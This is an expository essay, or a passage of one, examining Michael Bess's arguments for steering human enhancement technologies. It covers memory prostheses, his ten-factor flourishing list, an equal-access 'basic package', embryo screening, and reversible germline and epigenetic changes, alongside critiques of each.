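# Michael Bess's proposals for steering and governing human enhancement technologies

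## Who Michael Bess is and what he argues

Michael Bess is a historian of twentieth- and twenty-first-century Europe who studies how societies and their technologies affect each other. He has taught at Vanderbilt University since 1989. His earlier books deal with peace activists in the nuclear age, environmentalism in France and the moral choices of the Second World War. His work on human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic tools to raise human abilities and not only to heal, centres on *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (Beacon Press, 2015), published in Britain as *Make Way for the Superhumans*. The book surveys the technologies, then discusses justice and personal identity, and ends with the choices that societies face. Bess argues that people can direct these technologies and should start doing so while the technologies are young.

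### Drugs, devices and genes

In *Welcome to the Future* (2016), an essay adapted from the book, Bess sorts enhancements into drugs, bioelectronics and genetics. People with no medical need already take pills developed for narcolepsy or for an inability to stay focused, and many feel that they think better as a result. Bess writes of a boost to "perceived" ability, which is a weaker claim than a measured gain.

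Bioelectronic devices connect directly with the brain or the senses. Bess's main example is the work of Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California. Berger has spent decades developing an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, the brain structure that helps turn short-term experience into long-term memory. In 2006 his group built a chip that restored electrical processing across gaps in rats' hippocampal tissue. By 2011 the group could switch live rats' ability to form long-term memories on and off.

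Bess cites genetic work by Joe Tsien, a neuroscientist then at Princeton, who in 1999 engineered mice with raised activity in NR2B, a gene involved in learning. Bess says these mice did five times better than ordinary mice on tests of learning and memory. He thought major genetic changes in people were perhaps 20 or more years away, and that many might work by changing which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence.

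### Why the word resists definition

Bess offers only a loose definition of enhancement. In *Debates Over the Definition of "Enhancement"*, an online appendix to the book, he describes it as an intervention meant to change a person's traits by adding qualities or abilities that nobody would otherwise have expected in that person. This definition covers both zinc lozenges and infrared vision, so he sorts enhancements in three ways. An enhancement may be slight or drastic. It may strengthen a trait the person already has, supply one that other people have, or create one that no human being has ever had. Its value may lie in an advantage over competitors or in the benefit itself, as when a drug makes someone calmer.

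He needs the grading because he rejects the view that everything helpful is enhancement. In 2008, a group of British and American scholars argued in *Nature* that drugs for boosting cognition belong in the same general category as education and good health habits. Bess replies that a jumbo jet and a pogo stick both get a person off the ground, but that people learn little by classing them together. He leans, with some ambivalence, towards the freer access the scholars wanted, but he finds their argument unhelpful.

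A sharper definition of enhancement would need a baseline, and Bess finds that none of the candidates is stable. What counts as "normal" changes over time. By the political scientist James Flynn's figures, an American who scored an average 100 on an IQ test in 1918 would have scored 75 on the 1978 test. "Natural" is not a stable baseline either, since human activity has altered almost every biological process on the planet, including those inside the body. For "healthy", Bess uses the case of two ten-year-old boys, Johnny and Billy, who are both predicted to reach an adult height of five feet three inches. Johnny lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, while Billy has short parents and normal hormone levels. A doctor who treats only disease would give the hormone to Johnny and refuse Billy, although both boys can expect the same stigma and lost opportunities.

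The case does not show that the line between treatment and enhancement is blurred, as Bess wants it to, because the doctor easily tells the two apart. It makes another point more strongly than he wants, that even a clear line can have nothing to do with what matters to the two boys. That is a good reason to judge an intervention by its effect on people's lives. Bess does not discard the old distinctions altogether. He still considers mending a broken arm different from fitting a bionic one that can throw a ball 300 yards.

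### Speed and pressure

Bess expects enhancement to spread over four or five decades, a century at most. The shift from stone to metal tools, or from hunting to farming, took centuries or longer, which gave people time to develop new habits and values. Enhancement spreads because people compete for jobs and status, parents want their children to succeed, companies see large profits, and libertarians claim for each person the right to alter his or her own body and mind. Once many people have taken an enhancement, the standard of normal performance rises, and those who would rather abstain fall behind. On his web page for *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, Bess calls contemporary society "dangerously unprepared" for all this. In the 2016 essay he concludes that "restraint is the smarter path", by which he means putting off the radical changes until society has had a chance to gauge their consequences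 and adjust.

Much of this argument depends on timing. If the technologies come slowly, institutions will have the time Bess says they lack. His essay gives a date for only one forecast. He reported that Berger believed the first human trials of a hippocampal prosthesis could well be taking place around 2025, a date that has now passed.

Some observers expected the device sooner. *Prostheses for the will*, a 2014 article, noted that nobody had yet used a hippocampal prosthesis in a human and suggested that one might be ready for implantation within five years.

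Experiments on people did come early. In March 2018, Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center announced a pilot study that its researchers had run with Berger's group, in *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*. The eight participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient looked at a simple image and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five on a screen. The researchers recorded how neurons in the hippocampus fired during correct answers, used a mathematical model to derive a pattern for successful memory, and then played that pattern back as electrical stimulation while the patient repeated the task. Performance rose 37 percent above baseline. In a second test, where patients had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes after first seeing them, it rose 35 percent.

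Later results were more mixed. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler method on 14 epilepsy patients, using a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, with gains outnumbering losses by almost two to one. The electrodes were removed once the patients' medical monitoring was over, and the researchers describe an implantable prosthesis as something for the future.

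It was still in the future in 2026. Dong Song, a longtime collaborator of Berger's, lists the method's limits in *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* (2026): the devices record from and stimulate too few neurons, researchers control the effects of the stimulation imperfectly, and the memory tasks are narrow. In a review published that August, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues count only eight patients for the original method and warn that others have generalised too freely from small groups. The review is about the hardware that engineers would still have to develop for long-term use.

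A rival design is closer to clinical use. Nia Therapeutics, which the psychologist Michael Kahana co-founded, has built a wireless implant that records from four brain regions. When it detects that a memory is failing to form, it stimulates the lateral temporal cortex, outside the hippocampus. In an earlier randomised study of epilepsy patients with a history of brain injury, this kind of stimulation improved recall by 19 percent. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the implant "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval. The company said it would apply that year to begin a first study in people. Penn Today's *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory* (2026), a university report from August, describes Kahana's team as closer than ever to a treatment.

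Berger's prediction came true seven years early if a trial means an experiment with temporary electrodes, but 2025 was too early for a prosthesis that a patient can live with. These are all attempts at repair, and Bess's larger worry is that devices for repair readily become devices for enhancement. The 2024 experiment gives that worry little support so far. Nearly all the gains that Roeder and colleagues found were in patients whose memory was already impaired and who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The study had only 14 patients and, as the researchers acknowledge, used inaccurate stimulation patterns, so it cannot rule out a benefit to healthy people. But a device that helps a damaged memory may not improve a healthy one, and society seems to have somewhat longer to prepare for memory implants than talk of a coming wave suggests. The same is not true of drugs, which healthy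 people already take.

### Between a ban and a rush

Bess expects enhancement to divide people as bitterly as abortion does. In *Long May We Run*, a 2016 interview with the historian Peter Kuryla, he predicted that some people would want to ban the technologies altogether, others would want to adopt as many as they could, and most would try to decide case by case. He counts himself among the last group.

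According to the philosopher John Messerly's *Review of Michael Bess', Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (2016), Bess traces the debate over enhancement back to the Enlightenment. Writers such as Voltaire and Kant believed that reason could go on improving human life, whereas Edmund Burke and other conservatives thought human nature was more or less fixed and expected greed and violence to recur. Bess combines the hope of the first tradition with the humility of the second and calls the result "chastened optimism". In practice, this means adopting innovations in small steps and remembering how earlier ones turned out.

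Bess argues that a complete ban would fail because people would turn to a black market or to countries with looser rules. He still expects some categories of enhancement to be dangerous enough to justify banning them. Messerly places him "a bit toward the conservative side" and senses more fear than excitement in the book. That reading seems fair, since Bess asks advocates of radical change to wait until its consequences are clearer but makes no matching demand of those who would keep human beings as they are.

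### Values for the time being

Deciding case by case requires a standard, and it is not obvious that people alive today have the right to set one for the people of 2500. Bess addresses this problem in *Viral Frankenstein*, an essay for the journal The Common Reader, and rejects two ways of avoiding it.

One position Bess rejects is that present human abilities are good enough for all time. He objects that abilities and morals have always changed. Average IQ rose by about 25 points between 1918 and 1978, and he says a freeze imposed in 1918 would have prevented the rise. Societies have also abolished slavery and extended women's rights, and a generation that fixed its values forever would have prevented such moral progress. He addresses this argument to people who reason from a secular standpoint. Religious believers may have other grounds for leaving human nature alone.

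The IQ example is weaker than it looks. Bess reports in his appendix on definitions that Flynn tentatively attributed the rise to better education, literacy and nutrition. A ban on biological redesign in 1918 would not have affected schools or diets, so scores would presumably have risen anyway. In the same appendix, Bess doubts that people in 1918 were really so much less intelligent, which makes it odd to count the whole rise as a gain in human performance. The moral half of the argument is stronger, but calling the end of slavery progress, and not merely change, relies on a standard that seems much more than provisional.

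The other way to avoid the question of what human beings should become is to conclude that, since values change, nobody can answer it. Bess calls this an abdication of responsibility, because market forces and cultural fads would then decide the question by default. He imagines a woman who stays at home day after day stimulating her brain's pleasure centres with an electronic device. Relativists can say only that they would not choose such a life themselves, and they could say nothing stronger against parents who engineered a child as an organ donor.

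Defenders of the market need not be relativists, however. A libertarian can firmly believe in the right over one's own body and still condemn engineering a donor child, who never consented. The charge of having no values doesn't apply to that libertarian, so Bess has to rely on his other objections to an unregulated market, that it would widen the gap between rich and poor and push everyone into a race for upgrades.

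His own answer is to act on present values with some confidence while expecting to revise them. He compares the human species to a 17-year-old choosing a college. She knows that her education may well change what she wants from life, but she still decides where to apply, which part of the country to live in and what she will probably study, because she needs principles to guide her now.

The comparison has an obvious limit. The student is choosing for herself, and if she is wrong she can change her subject or move to another college. Parents who alter a child's genes are choosing for someone else, who may have no way back. Provisional values therefore fit best with changes that leave later people free to decide again, and this is one reason why reversibility matters so much in what Bess recommends. His main proposals are these:

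- Judge each enhancement by whether it helps people to flourish, using a list of ten conditions of a good life.
- Give every adult citizen access on equal terms to what Bess (2015) calls the "basic package" of enhancements, with no duty to use it.
- Prefer changes that people can later undo.
- Postpone extreme modifications, after which a person might no longer be clearly human.
- Govern enhancement through law, international agreement and public debate.

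## Judging enhancements by human flourishing, and giving everyone access

Bess takes his provisional values from two fields that study what makes a life go well. Positive psychology took shape in the 1990s, when Martin Seligman, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and others objected that psychologists knew a great deal about mental disorders but little about how people thrive. The capabilities approach began with the economist Amartya Sen, who was dissatisfied with how his colleagues thought about poverty and looked instead at what people are able to do and be. A right to vote, for instance, means more to citizens who have the schooling and income to use it well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later turned Sen's idea into a checklist of ten capabilities.

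In his essay for The Common Reader, Bess argues that the word "enhancement" implies an improvement, so we should ask whether any change to body or mind contributes to human flourishing. He wants the answer to consider both the person who uses the enhancement and society once much of the population has adopted it.

### How Bess built the list

In *Appendix F*, Bess explains his method. He started from *Character Strengths and Virtues* (2004), in which Seligman and his fellow psychologist Christopher Peterson group 24 strengths, such as curiosity and forgiveness, under six virtues. He then compared it with the ten capabilities in Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011). He thought the psychologists had listed what promotes flourishing and Nussbaum had listed what it requires.

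Bess merged items that overlapped between the two lists. He combined the psychologists' "humanity", which covers love, kindness and social intelligence, with Nussbaum's "affiliation" to form interpersonal connectedness. He made new headings for important items that appeared on only one list. Security, for example, covers Nussbaum's life, bodily health and bodily integrity, none of which the psychologists had included. He ended up with ten factors, six for the individual and four for society.

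| Factor | Level | From Nussbaum | From Peterson and Seligman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Individual | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity | – |
| Dignity | Individual | Affiliation; control over one's environment | Justice |
| Autonomy | Individual | Practical reason; control over one's environment | Courage |
| Personal fulfilment | Individual | Senses, imagination and thought; play | Transcendence; wisdom and knowledge; courage |
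| Authenticity | Individual | – | Wisdom and knowledge; courage |
| Pursuit of practical wisdom | Individual | Practical reason; other species | Wisdom and knowledge; temperance |
| Fairness | Social | Control over one's environment | Justice |
| Interpersonal connectedness | Social | Emotions; affiliation | Humanity; temperance |
| Civic engagement | Social | Affiliation | Justice |
| Transcendence | Social | – | Wisdom and knowledge; transcendence; humanity; temperance |

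Bess admits that the sorting took many "judgment calls" that could have gone differently, and he invites readers to suggest changes. Some are odd. For instance, he places Nussbaum's concern for other species under practical wisdom.

The overlaps matter more, because wisdom and knowledge contributes to four of the ten factors, while staying alive appears under only one. Counting the factors each enhancement improves would therefore rank a drug for curiosity above resistance to cancer. The list is useful as a reminder of what to look at, but not as a scoring system.

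### A pleasure device and a longer life

Bess's example of a bad enhancement, the woman who stays at home with her pleasure device, is an easy case because she does badly on nearly all the factors, so nobody has to decide how much each one counts. She feels wonderful, but she sees nobody, learns nothing and takes no part in public life. She therefore fares badly on connectedness, practical wisdom, civic engagement and most of what Bess puts under fulfilment. If she can no longer bring herself to stop, she has lost autonomy too.

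Bess has a further objection to a "happy pill", which would apply even to moderate use. He applies the philosopher Neil Levy's phrase "mechanization of the self" to the pill. He argues that the good feeling has a simple, machine-like cause, when it ought to come from a person's struggles and relationships, so the user skips the things that make life worth living. This is a loss of authenticity, one of the ten factors.

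This objection is weaker than the first, because how much harm a pleasure does depends largely on what it displaces. A person who uses the device for ten minutes after work and then goes out to dinner with friends has lost little else. A depressed patient may need a drug before she can take up her friendships and plans again. The drug is a machine-like cause, but it restores the things that Bess says such causes bypass.

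A treatment that lengthens healthy life is harder to judge. In a 2016 interview with Vox, excerpted in Afflictor's *What's Happening Is Bigger Than Any One Of Us*, Bess imagines people who are 100 years old and feel 45. They would gain security and have extra decades for plans, play and learning. But in 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, feared that vigorous old people would keep their positions and that society would stop renewing itself.

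The science writer Ronald Bailey (2011), in *The Case for Enhancing People*, answered that the young don't wait for their elders to make room, and gave the example of Bill Gates, who started Microsoft at 19. He added that innovation has been fastest in the societies where people live longest. That is weak evidence, since wealth could explain both the innovation and the longer lives.

Suppose the Council was half right, and the treatment gives each user 30 good years but makes it harder for anyone under 50 to get a senior job or win an election. It would then increase security and fulfilment but reduce fairness and civic engagement. Bess's appendix gives no weights for these factors, so two people who agreed on every fact could reach opposite verdicts.

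A conflict can arise even within a single factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of a longer life that brings prolonged frailty. Nussbaum lists life and bodily health separately, which makes the conflict easy to see, but Bess puts both under security. Nussbaum also partly addresses trade-offs by asking governments to bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each capability, where a surplus of one does not make up for a shortfall in another. This rule would allow the treatment as long as younger people kept a decent chance of work and office. Bess's appendix includes her items but not this rule.

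### The morality pill

Bess's verdict on moral enhancement suggests that he gives some factors more weight than others. In Messerly's account, Bess considers a pill that would make people more likely to behave ethically by strengthening their altruism without completely overriding their free will. Bess rejects it, arguing that intention is a large part of what makes an act moral and that the pill interferes with intentions. He accepts that free will has bad consequences but thinks it is worth keeping despite them.

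Messerly thinks that preserving moral meaning would require giving up a great deal for something that may be an illusion anyway. He would not mind losing the idea if the world became a better place, and he admits that this reveals his utilitarian preferences.

The pill does rather well on the ten factors. Kindness, fairness and good citizenship are among the elements Bess collected, and more of them would presumably mean fewer victims. The main factors against the pill are autonomy and authenticity. Bess decides that these outweigh the benefits, which a reader could not have predicted from the list alone.

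His argument also works better against some uses of the pill than others. A government that put it in the water supply would be changing people's intentions without their knowledge. But a woman who knows she has a short temper, and takes the pill to treat her children better, already has a good intention before she takes it. Messerly's position has the opposite problem, because if only the results count, he has little reason to limit the pill to volunteers.

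### The basic package

Fairness is one of the ten factors, and Bess also gives it a policy of its own. Purdue University (2017) quoted him as calling a wider gap between rich and poor "the most blatant risk" of these technologies. In The Common Reader, he writes that if only the rich can afford to enhance themselves and their children, the result could be a caste system "inscribed into biology itself", and equality of opportunity would become permanently unworkable.

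Bess does not believe effort could close the gap between enhanced and unmodified people. He told Kuryla that the film *Gattaca* had disappointed him because its unmodified hero catches up with genetically engineered rivals through hard work and willpower. He prefers *Limitless*, in which a drug boosts intelligence so much that he thinks its users would soon rule the world.

His remedy is the basic package, which would be voluntary and open to all adults on a "rigorously equal basis". National governments could distribute the enhancements themselves, or regulate a private market and pay part of the cost. In the Vox interview, which Currier (2016) quotes in *Genetically engineered humans will arrive sooner than you think*, Bess said that a rich country like the United States would have to "become Sweden" and share the benefits among all its citizens. He thought this would be hard, and that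 doing it for the whole planet would be far harder.

Bailey's essay takes up a calculation by the journalist Charles Mann, who supposed that a longevity treatment might cost $15,000 per person each year, about as much as HIV drugs did then. Treating 80 million older Americans would cost $1.2 trillion a year. That was more than 8 percent of the American economy when Bailey wrote, but it would be less than 1 percent of the $128 trillion economy that one study forecast for 2077. The comparison is optimistic because it assumes that the price stays the same while the economy grows ninefold. Still, it suggests that a rich country could pay for at least one expensive treatment after decades of economic growth.

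Bess is less clear about what "basic" means. He proposes a basic package, but in the next sentence he gives every adult the option of "the full range of enhancements". If the package is only a minimum, the rich can buy better versions, and the gap returns at a higher level of enhancement. If it is the full range on rigorously equal terms, the state has to stop people from buying anything better, and Bess expects bans to fail. A government could probably deliver no more than a minimum that rises as prices fall.

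Somebody also has to choose what goes into the package. If officials used the ten factors to choose, they would turn a guide for private reflection into public policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars distrust any official account of the human virtues because past regimes imposed religious and political ideals. Bailey fears that a government impressed by an enhancement's benefits would impose it. Bess's condition that nobody has to use the package is meant to prevent the state from compelling people, but competition can still put pressure on them.

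### The upgrade race

Suppose that Ana scores 100 on whatever an employer measures and Ben scores 105. At first only Ben can afford an enhancement worth ten points, so his lead grows to 15. Then the basic package gives Ana the same ten points, so the scores become 110 and 115 and his lead returns to 5. This is fairer, because Ben's money no longer buys him anything extra.

But Ben still gets the job, just as he would have if neither had taken anything, and now neither can easily stop. Ben would fall to 105 and lose to Ana if he gave up the enhancement, and Ana would trail by 15 if she did. When a new version adds another ten points, they face the same choice again.

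Bess (2017) recognizes this problem in *Bioenhancements*, where he warns of "constant cycles of upgrades" just to keep up. The abstract of his lecture that year, *Your Grandchildren Redesigned*, includes a joke about successive models of people named after versions of Windows: "Humans 95, Humans XP, Humans 10". He advises people not to measure their worth by their performance. That advice may help Ana bear losing the job, but it will not change how the employer chooses.

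This result holds only for abilities whose value lies in having more of them than other people do, which economists call positional goods. Height is largely positional. If everybody grew ten centimetres, nobody would stand out, and everyone would need a longer bed. Health is not a positional good. If Ana becomes resistant to cancer, she benefits just as much when Ben is resistant too.

Intelligence belongs partly to each group, because it helps people both to beat their rivals and to do better work. If their ten points let Ana and Ben each produce 10 percent more, their customers benefit even though the pair's ranking hasn't changed. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Bailey cites, argues that some mental enhancements would even become more valuable as they spread, just as a personal computer is more useful when many people have one. He counts literacy as one of these enhancements.

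A government could therefore begin with health and with abilities that bring benefits when many people share them, and leave out those that only change who ranks ahead of whom. Bess does not make this distinction in his terms for the package.

Equal access would not make people alike, either. Bess suggests that enhanced people might sort themselves into clusters with similar traits, and that these clusters might drift apart until differences in body and ability fed stereotypes and open conflict. Even a perfectly fair distribution of enhancements could therefore greatly damage connectedness.

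### Two defences of freer access

Bailey, writing four years before Bess's book appeared, thought such dangers overblown. He cites Elizabeth Fenton, who argued in the journal *Bioethics* in 2008 that greater intelligence or athletic ability does not threaten health, imagination, emotion, practical reason or friendship, which are the kind of goods on Nussbaum's list. This is surely right for a single user. But Bess's social factors concern what happens when millions of people use an enhancement, and an upgrade race can wear people out without damaging anyone's abilities.

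Bailey also calls genetically engineered inequality a "bioethical phantom". He expects the first enhancements to be pills that nearly everyone can have, and he expects later genetic engineering to give children good genes that other children already carry. He adds that political equality never depended on biology, since slavery and aristocracy existed among people with the same biology as ours. That history supports his point about legal rights, but Bess worries that people will lose a fair chance to rise in the world, which can happen even if they keep every legal right.

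Supporters of "genomic liberty" hold that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes, and that the state should interfere only in exceptional cases, such as changes that are clearly very unsafe. They can regret unequal access and still deny that a government may forbid some couples to use the technology because others can't yet afford it. They also expect the technology to become cheaper, and they argue that healthier and cleverer children would benefit other people too, as better schools do. Critics reply that prices may not fall soon enough to prevent resentment, especially between rich countries that can subsidise the technology and poor ones that can't.

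A country could have both genomic liberty and Bess's basic package, because a right against interference does not rule out a subsidy. The two conflict only if Bess's equal terms require the state to hold back the rich as well as help the poor.

### Embryo screening

Companies already sell a modest version of the technologies these writers debate, called polygenic embryo screening. A laboratory tests the embryos that a couple has produced through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and predicts each embryo's risk of common diseases and sometimes its height or intelligence. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without altering its genes.

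In autumn 2025 the company Nucleus Genomics advertised in New York's subway with slogans such as "Have your best baby" and "Have a taller baby", as Fechtel (2026) describes in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*. A scientist at a rival firm, Herasight, said that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points. Fechtel worries that the mere existence of such services will make future parents ask whether they are doing enough. Advertisements suggest what a company hopes will sell, but they don't show how many parents feel pressured. Still, these advertisements appeal to a desire for advantages that lose their value when everybody has them.

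The promised advantage is also smaller than it sounds. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos and cautions that the estimate does not prove any real benefit. If the figure is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, a couple choosing at random would get an embryo near the middle on average, so testing would gain them only about seven points even if the model were accurate.

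Embryo screening is expensive for now. *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026), an episode of Kim Komando's technology show, covers Herasight's service, though the price in the title is a rough guide at best. At that price, screening for each of the roughly 3.6 million births a year in the United States would cost about $90 billion, not including IVF, which most parents never go through. The service has started as a product for people with money, though Bailey may still be right that such technologies will become cheap.

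A government that wanted to subsidise only the medical part of embryo testing would have trouble separating it from the rest. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, points out that the technology now reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful, and asks where to draw the line. If the government paid for the disease screening, it would have to decide whether clinics could share the other predictions too.

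In any case, the basic package is poorly suited to embryo screening. Bess offers it to adults for their own use, whereas parents who screen embryos are choosing for a child. He fears that the rich will enhance their children, yet he leaves open whether a poor couple could claim embryo screening as part of the package. If they could not, only families who can pay would get whatever advantages screening gives a child from birth.

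## Preferring reversible changes and postponing extreme ones

Parents who screen embryos make a choice the child can never reverse. Bess is more comfortable with changes that adults make to themselves. In the Vox interview that Afflictor excerpted, he imagines a 21-year-old who studies the options and decides to shape "the genetic component of my being". He contrasts this with a designer baby, whose parents decide before birth, and says the loss of autonomy is "deeply morally troubling to many people".

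The 21-year-old would use epigenetic modification, which alters gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same DNA but use different parts of it, partly because chemical tags keep some genes silent. Bess thinks people may one day adjust this system deliberately. He argues that this would be easier than rewriting DNA because the system already responds to a person's surroundings. People could make a change at any age, refine it as knowledge improved, or undo it and try another. Germline modification has none of these advantages. It alters the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo, so the change is present throughout the body and normally passes to the next generation.

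Bess praises flexibility in his essays, interviews and appendices, but he does not state a general rule that reversible enhancements should come before irreversible ones. He makes the point through this contrast, which combines two differences, since the 21-year-old both chooses for herself and can change her mind. But an adult may choose an operation that no surgeon can undo, and parents could give a three-year-old an epigenetic treatment that she could reverse at 18. Putting consent first would make the operation acceptable and the child's treatment suspect, while putting reversibility first would do the opposite.

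### Parents' choices and the child's autonomy

Bess sets out the case for consent in an appendix. In *Germline Engineering and Human Autonomy*, he explains that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought genetic selection by parents could reduce a child's autonomy in two ways. First, part of her innate make-up reflects somebody else's preferences, whether or not she knows it. Second, finding out can affect her choices. A girl who learns that her parents selected her for musical talent can go along with their plan or rebel against it, but either way the plan influences what she does.

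Bess adds that unchosen genes act as ballast against parental pressure. A father today can push his daughter towards the family business, but he did not design the free-spirited, musical side of her that resists. If he had chosen some of her genes, he might have shaped part of that resistance too.

Bess concedes that even the most controlling parents would have only a "limited and probabilistic" influence, because genes do not fix anyone's character in detail, and that children might learn not to let this influence bother them. Still, neither the musician nor anyone else could ever find out how much of her joy in music came from her parents' choice.

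Musicians whose parents started them on the violin at four already live with much the same doubt. Habermas replies, as Pugh (2015) explains in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, that a child can argue with her parents about violin lessons but cannot undo a genetic choice by arguing. Pugh also points out that Habermas never assumed that genes determine character, so Bess's concession does not refute him. Habermas objects that the child carries other people's intentions in her own body and cannot get rid of them, even if she rejects them.

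Defenders of germline editing reply that some genetic choices leave a child freer. In *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu note that parents constantly and deliberately steer their children. They argue that we object when this severely narrows the child's future or harms her directly. Editing out the gene for cystic fibrosis does the opposite by sparing her the disease's physical limits and the fear of it. They think this gain outweighs any loss of autonomy from her parents' control.

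This argument is persuasive about cystic fibrosis, but Habermas already permits treatment of that kind because practically anyone would consent to it. Musical talent is a harder case. The defenders' test gives a mixed result there, since talent opens one career and closes none unless the parents insist on that career, and parents can insist without changing a gene. Hardly anyone spared cystic fibrosis would want it back, so it matters little that the change is permanent. Being able to reverse a change is most valuable for traits that reasonable people might not want.

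### A chromosome with an off switch

Some engineers hope to make even germline changes reversible. In *Artificial Chromosomes and Flexible Germline Engineering*, Bess describes a scheme by the biotech entrepreneur Gregory Stock, who would leave the normal 46 chromosomes alone and add an artificial pair, numbers 47 and 48, at or near conception. Geneticists could load the new pair with whatever genes the parents wanted and test it beforehand.

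Stock would then build in two controls. The first, chemical switches, would let the carrier turn particular genes on or off by taking a pill, much as laboratory researchers already do with the antibiotic tetracycline. The second would stop the chromosome from reaching the carrier's children. The geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed placing short DNA sequences, called loxP sites, on either side of the added material. A drug would activate an enzyme that cuts out everything between them in the sperm or egg cells. He has shown in mice that this deletion works. The children could then receive a newer package or none.

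The parts of the scheme differ in how much the carrier could undo:

| Part of the change | Could the carrier undo it? |
|---|---|
| Passing the chromosome to her children | Yes, with a drug that deletes it from her sex cells |
| Activity of the added genes | Perhaps, with a chemical trigger |
| Growth that the genes have already affected | Largely not |
| Her parents' choice of genes | No |

Bess is not consistent about the second row. He first writes that people could adjust the added genes or shut them down at any point in their lives. In the next paragraph, he says that the package could be changed only between generations and that we would be "stuck for our entire lifetime" with it, though there might be a way to turn off the whole chromosome. Even a perfect switch would not reverse every effect of the genes. If they made a girl four inches taller, turning them off at 21 would not make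 her shorter.

The scheme would respect her autonomy much better if the genes were off from the start, because she could then decide at 21 whether to take the pill. This would not work for traits that form in childhood, which probably include many that parents would most like to choose.

Artificial chromosomes are a long way from use in people. Scientists made the first human one in 1997. It had about six million DNA base pairs, while most natural human chromosomes are ten to forty times larger. By 2011, scientists had artificial chromosomes working in human embryonic stem cells. Bess notes that extra genetic material can be dangerous, since a third copy of chromosome 21 causes Down syndrome.

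In June 2026, though, the company Life Biosciences announced that it had treated the first patient in a trial of a gene therapy that uses the chemical switch. The therapy is for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that a virus carries three genes into nerve cells of the eye, which researchers hope will make the cells behave like younger ones. The genes switch on when the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline and off when she stops. Because an adult patient consents to a change in one organ, the trial avoids most of Habermas's objections. But researchers fear that the genes could push some cells towards cancer, and stopping the antibiotic might not cure a tumour that had already begun to grow.

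### How far epigenetic editing has come

In 2016, Bess thought epigenetics was too new for anyone to predict how useful it would be. Researchers now use it on patients. An epigenetic editor combines a protein that finds a chosen stretch of DNA with others that add or remove chemical tags there. Khamsi (2026) explains in *Gene-editing startups are using CRISPR to treat diseases* that because the editor does not cut the DNA, it cannot cut in the wrong place or cause the rearrangements that sometimes follow a break.

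*Epigenetic editing approaches maturity* (Chang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first human trial of an epigenetic editor began in October 2022. Researchers gave 24 patients an editor aimed at MYC, a gene that drives many cancers, and detected the new epigenetic tags in DNA from the patients' blood. The company developing the editor later suspended work on it and looked for partners.

More recent trials target other diseases. *TUNE-401* (Gane, Jucov and colleagues, 2026) reported on 26 people with chronic hepatitis B. The treatment silences the virus's DNA in the liver, including copies inserted into the patient's genome. At the higher doses, three of five patients in one group lost a viral protein that doctors use as a sign of active infection, and four of seven in another group no longer had measurable levels of the RNA from which the virus copies itself. Three patients had serious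 adverse events linked to the infusion and recovered within about a day.

The researchers describe the effect as lasting 17 months or more, but only the two patients on the lowest dose had been followed that long. The group on the highest dose had been followed for two to four months. *表观遗传编辑开辟下一代基因治疗新路径* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that the first patients in a trial for an inherited muscle disease gained about 0.4 kilograms of muscle on average in the six months after a single treatment. People with the disease normally lose muscle. Trials at this stage mainly measure safety and tolerability, as *Advances and clinical potential of epigenome editing* notes, so these results are only encouraging signs.

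Researchers have reversed gene silencing in mice. In *A potent epigenetic editor targeting human PCSK9*, Tremblay, Xiong and colleagues (2025) silenced a gene that raises cholesterol. The effect of one dose lasted at least a year, even after the researchers removed part of the liver and it grew back. They then gave some of the mice a second editor, designed to remove the tags that silenced the gene. Chang and colleagues report that this restored the gene's product to about 90 percent of its original level, and that it stayed near normal for the eight weeks of observation. The silencing treatment also cut LDL cholesterol by about 70 percent in monkeys, but the researchers reversed it only in mice.

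Nobody has yet shown such a reversal in a person. The hepatitis trial does not include a reversal stage, understandably, since few patients would want the virus reactivated. Chang and colleagues write that what doctors would need for reversal, such as ways to monitor the silenced gene and safety data on the second editor, is "currently entirely absent". It is also unclear whether a patient's immune system would tolerate the second infusion.

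Bess's picture of people who "tweak, adjust, boost and upgrade at will" looks too optimistic. The effects of early epigenetic tools wore off within about a week, which researchers treated as a defect. They have since worked to make the changes last, and one system has kept a gene silent through more than 450 cell divisions. The longer a change lasts, the more a patient who wants to undo it depends on a second treatment that also works. All the human trials are for treating diseases, and none is meant to alter memory or character.

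### Changes that people cannot afford to undo

Suppose the medical problems disappear. An air traffic controller improves her memory at 25 with a fully reversible treatment. By 40, most of her colleagues have done the same, and her employer has doubled the number of aircraft each controller handles. A clinic could return her memory to its original level in an afternoon, but she would lose her job.

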